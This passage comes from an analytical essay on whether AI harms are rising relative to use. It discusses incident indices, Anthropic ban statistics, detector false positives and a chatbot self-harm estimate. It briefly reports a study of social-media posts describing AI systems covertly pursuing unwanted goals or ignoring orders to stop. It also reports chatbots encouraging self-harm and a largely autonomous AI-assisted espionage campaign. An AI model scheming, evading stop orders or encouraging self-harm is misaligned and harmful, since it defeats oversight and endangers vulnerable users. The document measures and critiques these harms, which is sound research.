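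DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware, where no provider monitors their use. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back for help with the editing. If the user had done the editing with Qwen too, OpenAI's records would have contained one refused request, and the refusal would have looked like a success.

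Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use one provider and better safeguards drive away half of them. If 300 move to a less careful rival and 200 to open-weight models, the first provider can report that its fraud rate has halved, although there are as many fraudsters as before. If providers pooled their records and could recognise the same people under different names, they might find the 300, but they would still miss the 200 using open-weight models. Real offenders probably move less easily than this. Some will give up, and others will get less done with a weaker model. But the first provider can't see how many do either, so its falling rate is much better evidence about its own service than about the total amount of fraud. A rising rate can mislead in the same way if offenders arrive from a rival that has tightened its controls.

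### An incident index set against use

Insurers have reason to want a measure of use, because they have to set a price for a given amount of activity. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build the AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They wanted to know only whether AI incidents or AI use had grown faster from 2023 to 2025, and did not estimate the absolute rate of either.

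The incident index averages four series. Two are counts of AI Incident Database entries that involve generative or other advanced AI and of lawsuits over such systems. The other two combine disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, including content moderation, account bans and child-safety reports. The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending on model access, which is given double weight. Each series is expressed as a multiple of its 2023 value, which makes it possible to compare growth in things that can't sensibly be added together, such as lawsuits and banned accounts.

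By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.3 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and without each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the other version, which used only the two companies' disclosures to measure incidents. The researchers attribute this rise partly to missing data, since Anthropic has no ban figures for 2023 and made no child-safety reports that year.

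Dropping series from the analysis shows whether one or two of them drive the result, but not whether most of them share a bias. The authors suspect that people report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the incident index grow too slowly. Company disclosures tend to grow too quickly, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations. Usage measured in tokens may also be biased, because newer models use far more tokens for a small gain in performance, and Google's token figures include the AI in ordinary searches. The authors call the validity of the incident index weak and consider three annual data points too few to establish a trend.

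The published numbers also don't quite fit the paper's description of the index as a simple average. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, so leaving out the AI Incident Database should raise the incident index from 3.8 to no more than about 5. The paper gives 5.9. The most likely explanation is how the index handles series with no figure for 2023, which the paper doesn't fully explain. The exact size of the fall therefore deserves little weight.

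Only one of the paper's comparisons uses incidents and usage from the same provider. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of incidents to messages fell by only about an eighth, compared with an average fall of 56% a year in the main index. Even the smaller figure required a judgement about what to count. OpenAI had withdrawn a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the links in bulk, and these removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues left them out, which seems right, since the removals resulted from a change of policy rather than a rise in misuse.

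Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, carried out the analysis and has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable. But the paper also gives insurers a reason to worry, because the worst incidents seem to be getting worse. Its examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An index that counts every incident equally can't capture that change in severity.

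### Reports of AI scheming on X

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, compares its count of incidents with the amount of discussion instead of the amount of use. The researchers looked for cases in which an AI system covertly pursued goals that its users or developers didn't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an order to stop. They collected 3.4 million posts from X, published between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and another graded the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

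The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many. People might have been posting more about AI, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked two other totals. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Incidents per screened post nearly tripled. Better detection can't have caused this increase, because the same model graded every month's posts.

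The study adjusts for the volume of posts, which accounts for changes in attention. Of the four factors behind any count, this helps with the reporting rate but not with exposure. The study acknowledges that estimating how prone models are to scheming would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed and didn't. Several popular agent products came out during those months. If people's use of agents tripled over the same period, that would account for the rest of the rise, with no change in how often an agent misbehaves. The growth that Panto reports for Codex came mostly after the study ended, but it shows that use can triple within a few months.

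The adjustment for attention is also incomplete, because people may have learned to post better evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. Slightly clearer screenshots could have raised many posts to that score.

### When a rough denominator is enough

Someone who defends the use of counts can reply that an exact denominator is unnecessary if harm and use grow at very different speeds. The four factors show how different the speeds have to be. If detection and reporting are combined into one number, the share of true cases that reach the count, then:

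**change in harm rate = growth in count ÷ (growth in use × change in share of cases counted)**

Cases in the insurance index grew 3.8-fold while use grew 19.3-fold, so the harm rate can have risen only if the share of cases counted fell to less than about a fifth of its 2023 level. Journalists may have lost interest in routine AI failures, but a fall that large in two years seems unlikely, and OpenAI and Anthropic were probably detecting more misuse. Leaving out any single series of usage data still gives at least 15-fold growth in use. This is fairly good evidence that the kinds of incident in the index became rarer relative to use.

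The comparison within OpenAI has a much smaller margin for error. If the share of cases counted fell by about an eighth, a constant harm rate would look like a falling one, and a small change in the company's rules or in users' readiness to complain could cause that drop. In the study of posts on X, nobody knows whether agent use grew by more or less than a factor of three, so the rate may have risen or fallen.

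A wide gap is also inconclusive if reasonable measures of use give opposite trends, as they did for the provider whose fraud cases doubled per user but fell by 70% per agent hour. The same is true if cases have moved to places the count doesn't cover. The insurance index covers several providers, so movement between them matters less, but it would miss most of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. It also combines accidents with crimes. When accidents per unit of use fall, an ordinary customer can expect fewer failures from the same amount of work, but crimes per unit of use may fall only because honest people are using AI much more.

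## The case that imperfect counts can be corrected

The insurance index combines accidents with crimes because it covers many kinds of AI incident at once. Mengesha and colleagues think analysts can learn more from poor data by asking about one harm at a time. Their method, which takes an hour or two per question, estimates harm and exposure separately in two periods, then uses the two trends to judge whether the harm is getting better or worse.

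### A question precise enough to count

The analyst first writes a monitoring question in a fixed form: among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]? The subject is whoever or whatever is at risk, and the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm. The risk event is the harm to count, and the timeframe is the period covered. This question gives the analyst both a case definition and a denominator.

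In the paper's main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a conversation in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is one in which the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The example compares 2024 with 2025.

Someone more concerned with deaths could ask about suicides among teenage users instead, and would then need a different denominator. But a question can also be too narrow. Few database entries describe a teenager who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, but many more are near matches, such as entries about adults or attempts. Mengesha and colleagues treat many near matches as a sign that the analyst should broaden the question. They use a language model to match entries to the question. In a trial with two questions, the model agreed with human raters about as well as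 they agreed with one another, though at most four people rated each question.

### Four tiers of evidence and five possible answers

The analyst next estimates the harm and the exposure in each period, using the best evidence available, which falls into one of four tiers. At tier 1, an authoritative source gives the number directly. At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, for example by multiplying a census figure for older people by the share who reported in a survey that scammers had contacted them. At tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, the evidence falls to tier 4 and the analyst abstains. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates sets the confidence of the whole answer.

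The number of genuine cases in a news-based database usually gives only a lower bound on the true harm. The analyst then compares growth in harm with growth in exposure to see whether harm per unit of exposure has risen or fallen.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
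| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue as before |

The fifth class, unclassifiable, is for questions on which the analyst abstains or can't tell which way a trend is going. Mengesha and colleagues regard it as a finding in its own right, because it identifies a harm that nobody can yet track and the data needed to track it. None of the classes describes the size of a harm, so one classed as receding may still hurt more people than one classed as escalating.

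### The example of chatbots and self-harm

The news databases give a confusing lower bound for this question. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the language model's estimate of the harmful conversations in those entries rises from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 2025 entries account for nearly all of the increase. One covers an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers chatbot characters that seem designed to promote various harms. The OECD's monitor has eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

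These floors deserve almost no weight here, although Mengesha and colleagues describe them as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate. Their procedure is for analysts to abstain from judging a trend when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database has only two for 2024.

No authoritative source counts such conversations, so the main estimate relies on tier 2 evidence. The researchers estimate how many Americans use any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's weekly user count, its share of web traffic, and the share of its users who live in the US. This gives about 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assume that 0.15% of these people have a relevant conversation each week, which is about 51,000 at the start and 365,000 at the end. Adding up the months gives roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in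 2025.

To estimate how many of these went badly, they use OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to such users. They assume that 60% of answers were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 launched, and 8% from October, after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
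| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful conversations per conversation seeking support | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The paper inverts the last division, printing it as 3/1.7, but the figure of about 0.56 is right. Exposure tripled and harm per exposure fell by 44%, so the class is mitigating, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds.

### How sure the classification is

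All of these estimates could be badly wrong, so the analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of two on the 4 million harmful conversations means a 95% chance that the true number lies between 2 million and 8 million. The method treats each quantity as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and might be wrong by a multiple. If X is the estimate, u the factor and Z a random draw from a standard bell curve, then:

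**possible true value = X × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) ÷ 1.96**

A computer draws the four quantities many times and works out both trends for each draw:

**exposure trend = ln(later exposure ÷ earlier exposure)**

**harm-per-exposure trend = ln(later harm ÷ earlier harm) − exposure trend**

The method classes a trend above 0.05 as a rise, one below -0.05 as a fall, and anything in between, a change of less than about 5% in either direction, as flat.

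For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues chose a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these factors, exposure rises in almost every draw. Harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays flat in the rest. As a cautious adjustment, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the remaining 68% or so as classifiable. It then splits that share between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the original 82-to-14 proportion. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Under the model's own assumptions, the chance that harm per exposure fell is about 82%, though readers could easily mistake the 58.6% for it.

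The formulas also give a 95% interval for the change in harm per exposure, from an 82% fall to a 73% rise. The factors are rough judgements. If the factor for harm were three instead of two, "unclassifiable" would become the most likely class, at about 49%, and "mitigating" would drop to 39%.

The researchers also treated the harm and exposure estimates as independent in their random draws, although they had calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of chatbot users in 2025 by a fifth, they also overestimated harmful conversations by a fifth, and the errors cancel when one estimate is divided by the other. The result therefore depends far less on the number of users than on the assumed fall in undesirable answers from 60% to 8%.

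### How much depends on OpenAI

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was at least 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that, because such events are so rare, small differences in measurement could noticeably change the figure, and that later figures might not be comparable. OpenAI counted people with signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the monitoring question covers people who seek support, including over self-harm without suicidal intent.

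Mengesha and colleagues apply this one reading to every month of both years and to every chatbot, so their exposure trend reflects only growth in the number of users. It would miss any change in how often a user brings up suicide. There probably was some change, since a survey they cite found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Suppose the share of users with suicidal conversations also doubled, from 0.075% to 0.15%. Exposure would then have grown sixfold, and harmful conversations would have more than tripled, from 1.2 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure would still have fallen by 44%, because the correction halves both 2024 estimates. The class would be the same, but the growth in harm would look much more alarming.

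OpenAI could settle this by repeating the estimate. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and mentions new ways of testing models, but gives no new figure for suicidal conversations.

The response tests are a bigger problem. OpenAI deliberately built them from difficult conversations and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how much test results can differ from real use for Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Ash failed between 0.4% and 11.3% of the time on published suicide and self-harm tests. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found three mentions of self-harm that prompted no crisis resources, or 0.38% of the sessions that an AI judge had flagged, and no such failure involving suicide. The live product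 had an extra safety system that the tests left out, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Most of the researchers also work for Ash's maker. But the comparison suggests that the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million may be much too high.

An exaggeration of the same proportion in both years would not affect the trend. But there is reason to expect a larger exaggeration for 2024, because OpenAI built some of its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If two models each mishandle 10% of all conversations, but different ones, then on a test made only from the first model's failures, the first will score very badly and the second about 90%, although neither is safer. A test built this way makes a real improvement look larger than it is.

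OpenAI's figures for the size of the improvement differ. It estimated from live traffic that responses not fully meeting its standards fell by 65%, which fits the assumed drop from 20% to 8% after the October update. But when clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% would be 87%. If undesirable answers fell by 52% in August 2025 and stayed at that level, their share for the whole of 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. Harm per exposure would then have fallen by 29%, and with the same uncertainty factors the most likely class would be "unclassifiable", at about 56% probability.

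OpenAI's scores for the same two versions of GPT-5 differ between documents. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), acceptable answers on a test of self-harm intent rose from 87.4% for the August version to 93.3% for the October one, so failures almost halved. Sixteen days later, its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 89.3% for both versions, probably because the company had changed the test conversations. Scores on requests for self-harm instructions improved in both documents, so the update may well have helped, but comparing a score from one document with a score from the other could suggest a trend when only the test had changed. For GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026, OpenAI introduced another self-harm test, which simulates long conversations, and promised to investigate disparities between its tests and live use.

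An outside test gives no support to the idea that undesirable answers fell by two thirds when GPT-5 arrived. Robert Booth's *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (2025), in the Guardian, reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. According to Futurism, the test was run by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o refused to write. The gap of 11 answers could easily be chance, and the prompts also covered eating disorders.

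Outside testers can at least keep their prompts the same. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 prompts that its testers used before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Some protections held and others got worse. New accounts linked to a parent produced no alerts when testers discussed suicide or self-harm. In 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, OpenAI replies that linking accounts can take hours and that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers, who belong to the nonprofit Common Sense Media, say some accounts had been linked for long enough. Only OpenAI has the records needed to check this.

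This makes the middle position more dependent on the first than it appears. Mengesha and colleagues set out to show what public data can do, but their only sources for how often people discuss suicide with a chatbot, and how often it responds badly, are figures that OpenAI chose to publish. Even the large lower bound from the AI Incident Database for 2025 comes partly from an entry about a statement by OpenAI.

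### When a constant bias cancels out

The general argument for the method is that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods, and it doesn't depend on this example. Mengesha and colleagues add the condition that the way of measuring must stay fixed. The four-factor identity specifies what that requires.

The analyst's measure of exposure is incomplete, just as the count of cases is, so it captures only some share of the real exposure. Dividing the reported count by measured exposure then gives:

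**measured harm per exposure = harm rate × share of cases counted ÷ share of exposure counted**

Dividing the later period by the earlier one gives the change, where each "change" is a ratio:

**measured change = true change in harm rate × (change in share of cases counted ÷ change in share of exposure counted)**

The measured trend is correct when the part in brackets equals one. Suppose a database records 10% of cases in both years and the analyst's figures cover half of real use in both years. Measured harm per exposure will be a fifth of its true level each year, so if the true level doubles, the measured level doubles too. If the true level doubles but the database records 15% of cases in the second year, the measured level triples.

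This condition allows detection to double if reporting halves. It also allows the shares of cases and exposure counted to change a great deal, as long as they change together, as they do when an error in the number of chatbot users affects both sides of the self-harm estimate. But a trend in total harm has no exposure figure to offset changes in the share of cases counted, so that share has to stay constant.

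The condition is also stricter in one way, because it covers only errors that multiply the true number. False cases add to that number, so they can distort the trend even when they stay constant. If a database contains 100 real cases and 100 false ones, and the real cases double while the false ones stay at 100, the total rises from 200 to 300, an increase of only 50%.

The overall bias can also change even when each company's bias stays the same. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Suppose the true rate was always 0.15% for ChatGPT and 0.45% for other chatbots, perhaps because companion chatbots attract lonelier users. The true average would have risen from 0.21% to 0.27% just because people moved between products, and exposure would have grown almost fourfold instead of threefold. Mengesha and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest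 separate questions for teenagers and for companion chatbots, which would help if the companies that make companion chatbots published the figures.

Analysts have to use a better record to test whether the bracket is close to one in practice. In one test, Abraham and colleagues sorted self-driving car incidents into six phases using the AI Incident Database alone, and the phases agreed with those from mandatory crash reports hardly more often than chance.

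### Why deliberate harm is harder

Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and abstained on both. For cyberattacks, the question was how many of the large financial firms that attackers target with the help of AI suffer a data breach each year. They used reports from Verizon, a telecoms company that collects breach data from investigators, insurers and police. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

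Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, including 892 in the second year. If only 67 of those 892 were at large firms, and none of the first year's unknowns were, the fall from 117 to 50 breaches at large firms would disappear. Verizon's figures also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so the researchers assume that practically all sophisticated attacks now use it. Some of the evidence on how attackers use AI again comes from an AI provider, because Verizon's 2026 report uses Anthropic's records of 793 malicious actors.

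The larger obstacle is that nobody records exposure, which here means the number of attacks, including those that failed. Large firms tend to deal with failed attacks quietly. In Verizon's data, 87% of the recorded incidents at large financial firms were breaches in the first year, and 96% in the second. Attackers are very unlikely to succeed that often. Outside investigators probably hear about an attack mainly when it has worked.

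Data on harm are somewhat better for scams. Americans made about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and their reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI, so it doesn't show a trend. Older surveys suggest that only about one fraud victim in 20 complains to the authorities or a consumer body. The number of attempted scams is unknown. The researchers guess that attempts grew faster than losses. If so, scams would be classed as mitigating, and people might be learning to spot deepfakes.

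A fall in harm per attempt might also mean that attempts have become easier to make. Suppose scammers contact 1 million people and defraud 1,000, then use AI to contact 10 million the next year and defraud 2,000. Harm per attempt has fallen by 80%, but the number of victims has doubled. People want their conversations with chatbots, so a lower rate of harm per conversation means they can get the same support more safely. Nobody wants the extra scam messages, so a lower rate of harm per attempt is little reassurance, even when analysts can measure it.

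An alternative is to divide by the number of people scammers could reach. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has barely changed since 2023, so complaints of investment fraud per adult user rose by about half. But the classifier fails when the denominator is stable. It counts a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is flat, and it reduces the classifiable share to zero when exposure is as likely to have risen as fallen. If the number of internet users stays the same, it returns "unclassifiable" even if fraud increases tenfold. Analysts who study a harm in a stable population should report the change in harm per exposure and ignore the classification.

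The method can also fail for accidents. Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because state and local police, who run most of the searches, keep no public count of those searches. Police forces could start keeping one, since they know when they run a search. Criminals won't report their attempts, so counts of attacks must come from the targets or from the companies whose services the attackers use. For banks, the researchers suggest that the authorities who receive breach reports may already hold enough data to answer the question.

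## Did misuse rise, or did detection improve?

AI providers can count only the misuse they detect, and they keep changing their detectors. The three positions differ first on how much this matters. In the first months of COVID-19, epidemiologists also had to judge a trend while detection was changing.

### When testing changes faster than the disease

In a population without immunity, an epidemic normally grows exponentially, because each day's new infections are proportional to the number of people already infectious. But until 5 March 2020, Japan's total of confirmed COVID-19 cases rose by about the same number each day. Omori, Mizumoto and Chowell (2020), in *Changes in testing rates could mask the novel coronavirus disease (COVID-19) growth*, suggest the reason was that Japan had too few tests. If laboratories can confirm at most 50 cases a day, they will report about 50 whether 100 people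 fall ill or 1,000. Japan sharply increased its testing on 4 March, fourfold according to Hokkaido University's *Growth rate of the COVID-19 pandemic may be obscured*.

Hospital figures support this explanation. The numbers of hospitalised and severely ill patients depended less on testing capacity, and both showed signs of exponential growth. Omori and colleagues consider other explanations for the straight line, such as containment measures or a virus that spread in sporadic clusters, but either should have slowed hospital admissions too. The hospital figures are imperfect evidence, since they also followed a straight line after a brief exponential phase, perhaps because hospitals ran short of beds.

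A cut in testing can make a growing epidemic look like a shrinking one. In late 2022, China ended mandatory mass testing under its "zero-COVID" policy. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’* estimates that cases had been doubling about every five days just before the change. Lifting the restrictions should have helped the virus spread, but the official daily count began to fall after 27 November.

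Casework at an AI provider has the same weakness as Japan's laboratories. A team can complete only so many cases in six months. If misuse doubles and the team stays the same size, the number of completed cases may hardly change. If the company then doubles the team, that number may double even if misuse doesn't grow.

### What the share of positive tests adds

Health agencies often try to correct for the amount of testing by dividing positive tests by all tests, which gives the positivity rate. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* uses it to split the growth in cases into two parts:

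**growth in cases = growth in tests × growth in positivity**

An AI provider's equivalent of positivity is the share of reviewed accounts that reviewers judge to be misusing the model. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 accounts one year and confirms misuse in 300, then reviews 2,000 the next year and confirms it in 500. Confirmed cases rise by two thirds, but positivity falls from 30% to 25%. Without the extra reviews, the team would probably have reported no rise.

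The fall in positivity doesn't show that misuse became rarer, though. Reviewers usually start with the most suspicious accounts, so the second thousand would have contained fewer offenders in the first year too. COVID-19 testing had a similar bias. *Better public decisions on COVID-19* explains that some people took a test because they feared they were infected, which raised positivity, while others had to prove that they weren't, which lowered it. Positivity approaches the true infection rate only as testing approaches a random sample of the population. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* reports that in most US states, positivity tended to be lower when the state ran more tests.

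A rise in positivity while testing expands is therefore much better evidence of a growing epidemic than a rise in cases alone. This is less true of AI misuse, because the provider's staff review accounts that its classifiers flag. A better classifier flags accounts that are more likely to involve misuse, so positivity can rise without any increase in misuse. Outsiders can't make even this imperfect check on Anthropic's ban totals, because the company doesn't publish how many accounts it reviewed.

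### Rare misuse and false alarms

Flags also include false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when misuse is rare. Rogan and Gladen described the relation between flags and real cases in a 1978 paper on screening tests:

**flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)**

The first term is the share of all conversations that are misuse and get flagged. The second is the share that are innocent and get flagged. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, and a detector flags 90% of misuse and 0.1% of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it flags 900 of the 1,000 misuse cases and 999 of the 999,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. The table shows how the number of flags changes when one factor changes at a time.

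| Per million conversations | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | All flags | Change in flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | |
| Misuse doubles | 2,000 | 1,800 | 998 | 2,798 | Up 47% |
| Specificity slips to 99.8% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,998 | 2,898 | Up 53% |
| Specificity improves to 99.95% | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 1,400 | Down 26% |
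| Sensitivity improves to 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 1,999 | Up 5% |

If misuse doubles, the number of flags rises by only 47%, because the number of false alarms stays almost constant. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity raises the number of flags by more than 47%. Better detection can also reduce the number of flags, by wrongly flagging fewer innocent people.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but only if they have time to check every flag. If they can check only 1,000 flags, chosen at random, they will confirm about 474 cases before misuse doubles and about 643 after, a rise of 36%.

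When misuse is rare, false positives distort its measured rate more than they would in most studies of disease. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity*, a review of COVID-19 antibody surveys, calculates that the raw share of positive tests is within two percentage points of the true share if sensitivity and specificity are both at least 99%. That may be accurate enough when 10% of the population has had the disease, but if 0.1% of conversations involved misuse, a detector with 99% specificity would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations per million, or about ten for every real case.

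### From flags back to cases

A provider that knows its detector's error rates can rearrange the relation to estimate prevalence:

**prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

At the starting point, the flagged share is 0.1899%. Subtracting the 0.1% expected from false alarms leaves 0.0899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct 0.1%. But if specificity falls to 99.8% and the provider doesn't notice, the same calculation gives 0.21%, and the provider will believe misuse has more than doubled. If specificity is still 99.9% but the provider assumes 99.8%, the estimate falls below zero. When cases are rare, the formula subtracts one small number from another of similar size, so a tiny error in either can be larger than the result.

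Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate study that checked it against a more reliable test, the rapid test had an estimated sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The standard error is so large because the separate study included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none of them had, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

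AI providers would need to check far more than 32 innocent conversations, and they could. If the invented provider labelled 10,000 of them by hand and found ten false alarms, its 95% interval for prevalence would run from roughly 0.03% to 0.17%, too wide to rule out a doubling or a halving. With a million, the interval would be about 0.09% to 0.11%. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because 10,000 random conversations would contain only about ten real cases. The provider could test its detector on known cases, but it found most of those with its detectors, so the test would overestimate sensitivity.

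Edwards and colleagues advise researchers who compare two groups to use separate error rates for each if the test works differently in them. A provider comparing two periods would therefore have to measure the error rates again whenever it retrains a classifier, using real traffic instead of an artificial test set.

### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic overturned about 11% of the bans that people appealed in the first half of 2026. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so the share of wrongful bans among all 11.4 million should be lower, which means at most about 1.2 million wrongful bans. Total bans rose by almost 10 million from the previous half-year, so wrongful bans can't explain much of the rise unless Anthropic's reviewers reject most justified appeals.

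Growth in Anthropic's business may also explain a good part of the rise in bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives quarterly figures which imply that Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was between that of the quarters before and after it, the first-half figure was 2.7 to 5.9 times that of the previous half-year. Bans were 7.9 times as high. If bans grew in proportion to revenue, other causes would account for the remaining factor of 1.3 to 3, including more misuse per customer, better detection, stricter enforcement and fraudsters who open accounts in bulk. This range is rough, because revenue is a crude measure of use and many banned accounts may never have paid anything. But it suggests that a good part of the eightfold rise could have happened without any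 change in customers' behaviour or Anthropic's detectors.

### How much selection the 832-account study would need

Growth in the business can't explain why the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between the two halves of the study by Guru and colleagues, but selection could. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of riskier accounts for each less risky one. The odds rose from 0.50 to 1.28, or about 2.5-fold. They depend on the accounts that exist and on which of them enter the sample:

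**odds in the sample = true odds × (chance that a riskier account enters ÷ chance that a less risky account enters)**

Suppose Claude has 1,000 riskier malicious accounts and 2,000 less risky ones in both halves of the year. In the first half, a tenth of each group enters the sample, so 100 of the 300 sampled accounts, or 33%, are riskier. In the second half, a quarter of the riskier accounts and a tenth of the others enter the sample. Now 250 of the 450 sampled accounts, or 56%, are riskier, although the attackers are as dangerous as before.

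A 2.5-fold change in relative chances could build up over three stages. An account entered the study only if it came to Anthropic's attention, someone looked into it, and the record contained enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques. If the relative chance of a riskier account passing each stage rose by 36%, the combined rise would be about 2.5-fold. Smaller changes would explain only part of the result.

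| Rise in the relative chance that riskier accounts enter the sample | Second-half share at medium risk or above, had selection not changed |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 1.5-fold | 46% |
| 2-fold | 39% |
| 2.5-fold | 34% |
| 3-fold | 30% |

### Explanations for the rise in risk

Better classifiers are an obvious reason for such a change in selection. Some improvements that Guru and colleagues describe came from the study itself, so they were probably too late to affect it much. But Anthropic routinely uses its investigations to improve its detectors. One of the most important investigations took place during the study and, in November 2025, exposed the espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score of 100. Detectors improved using this case would have been more likely to find others like it.

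Investigators may also have changed what they looked for. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic credits most of its conventional weapons cases to internal investigations into suspected weapons development. A company that starts such an investigation will find cases it would otherwise have missed. For the same report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It would presumably have found far fewer without that search. Similarly, a team that had just uncovered a largely autonomous cyberattack had good reason to look for more.

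The spread of Claude Code is a weaker explanation. About 80% of the accounts used it over the whole year. If the two halves of the sample were similar in size, that share rose by at most 40 percentage points, from 60% to 100%. For this to raise the share of accounts at medium risk or above by 22.6 points, that share would have to be at least 56 points higher among Claude Code users than among everyone else. The study would probably have detected a gap that wide, but it found no significant difference between interfaces. Claude Code could still have affected which accounts were selected, because a coding agent leaves a detailed record of the commands it runs, which makes an attacker's techniques easier to identify.

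The scores may have drifted, because they depend partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers. If a retrained classifier gives the same behaviour a higher score, more accounts will be rated medium risk even if selection stays the same. A small drift may be enough to produce the whole shift. If the scores follow a bell curve, every account's score would have to rise by about 0.6 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about six points out of 100, and the part of the score that uses the classifiers is worth up to 30.

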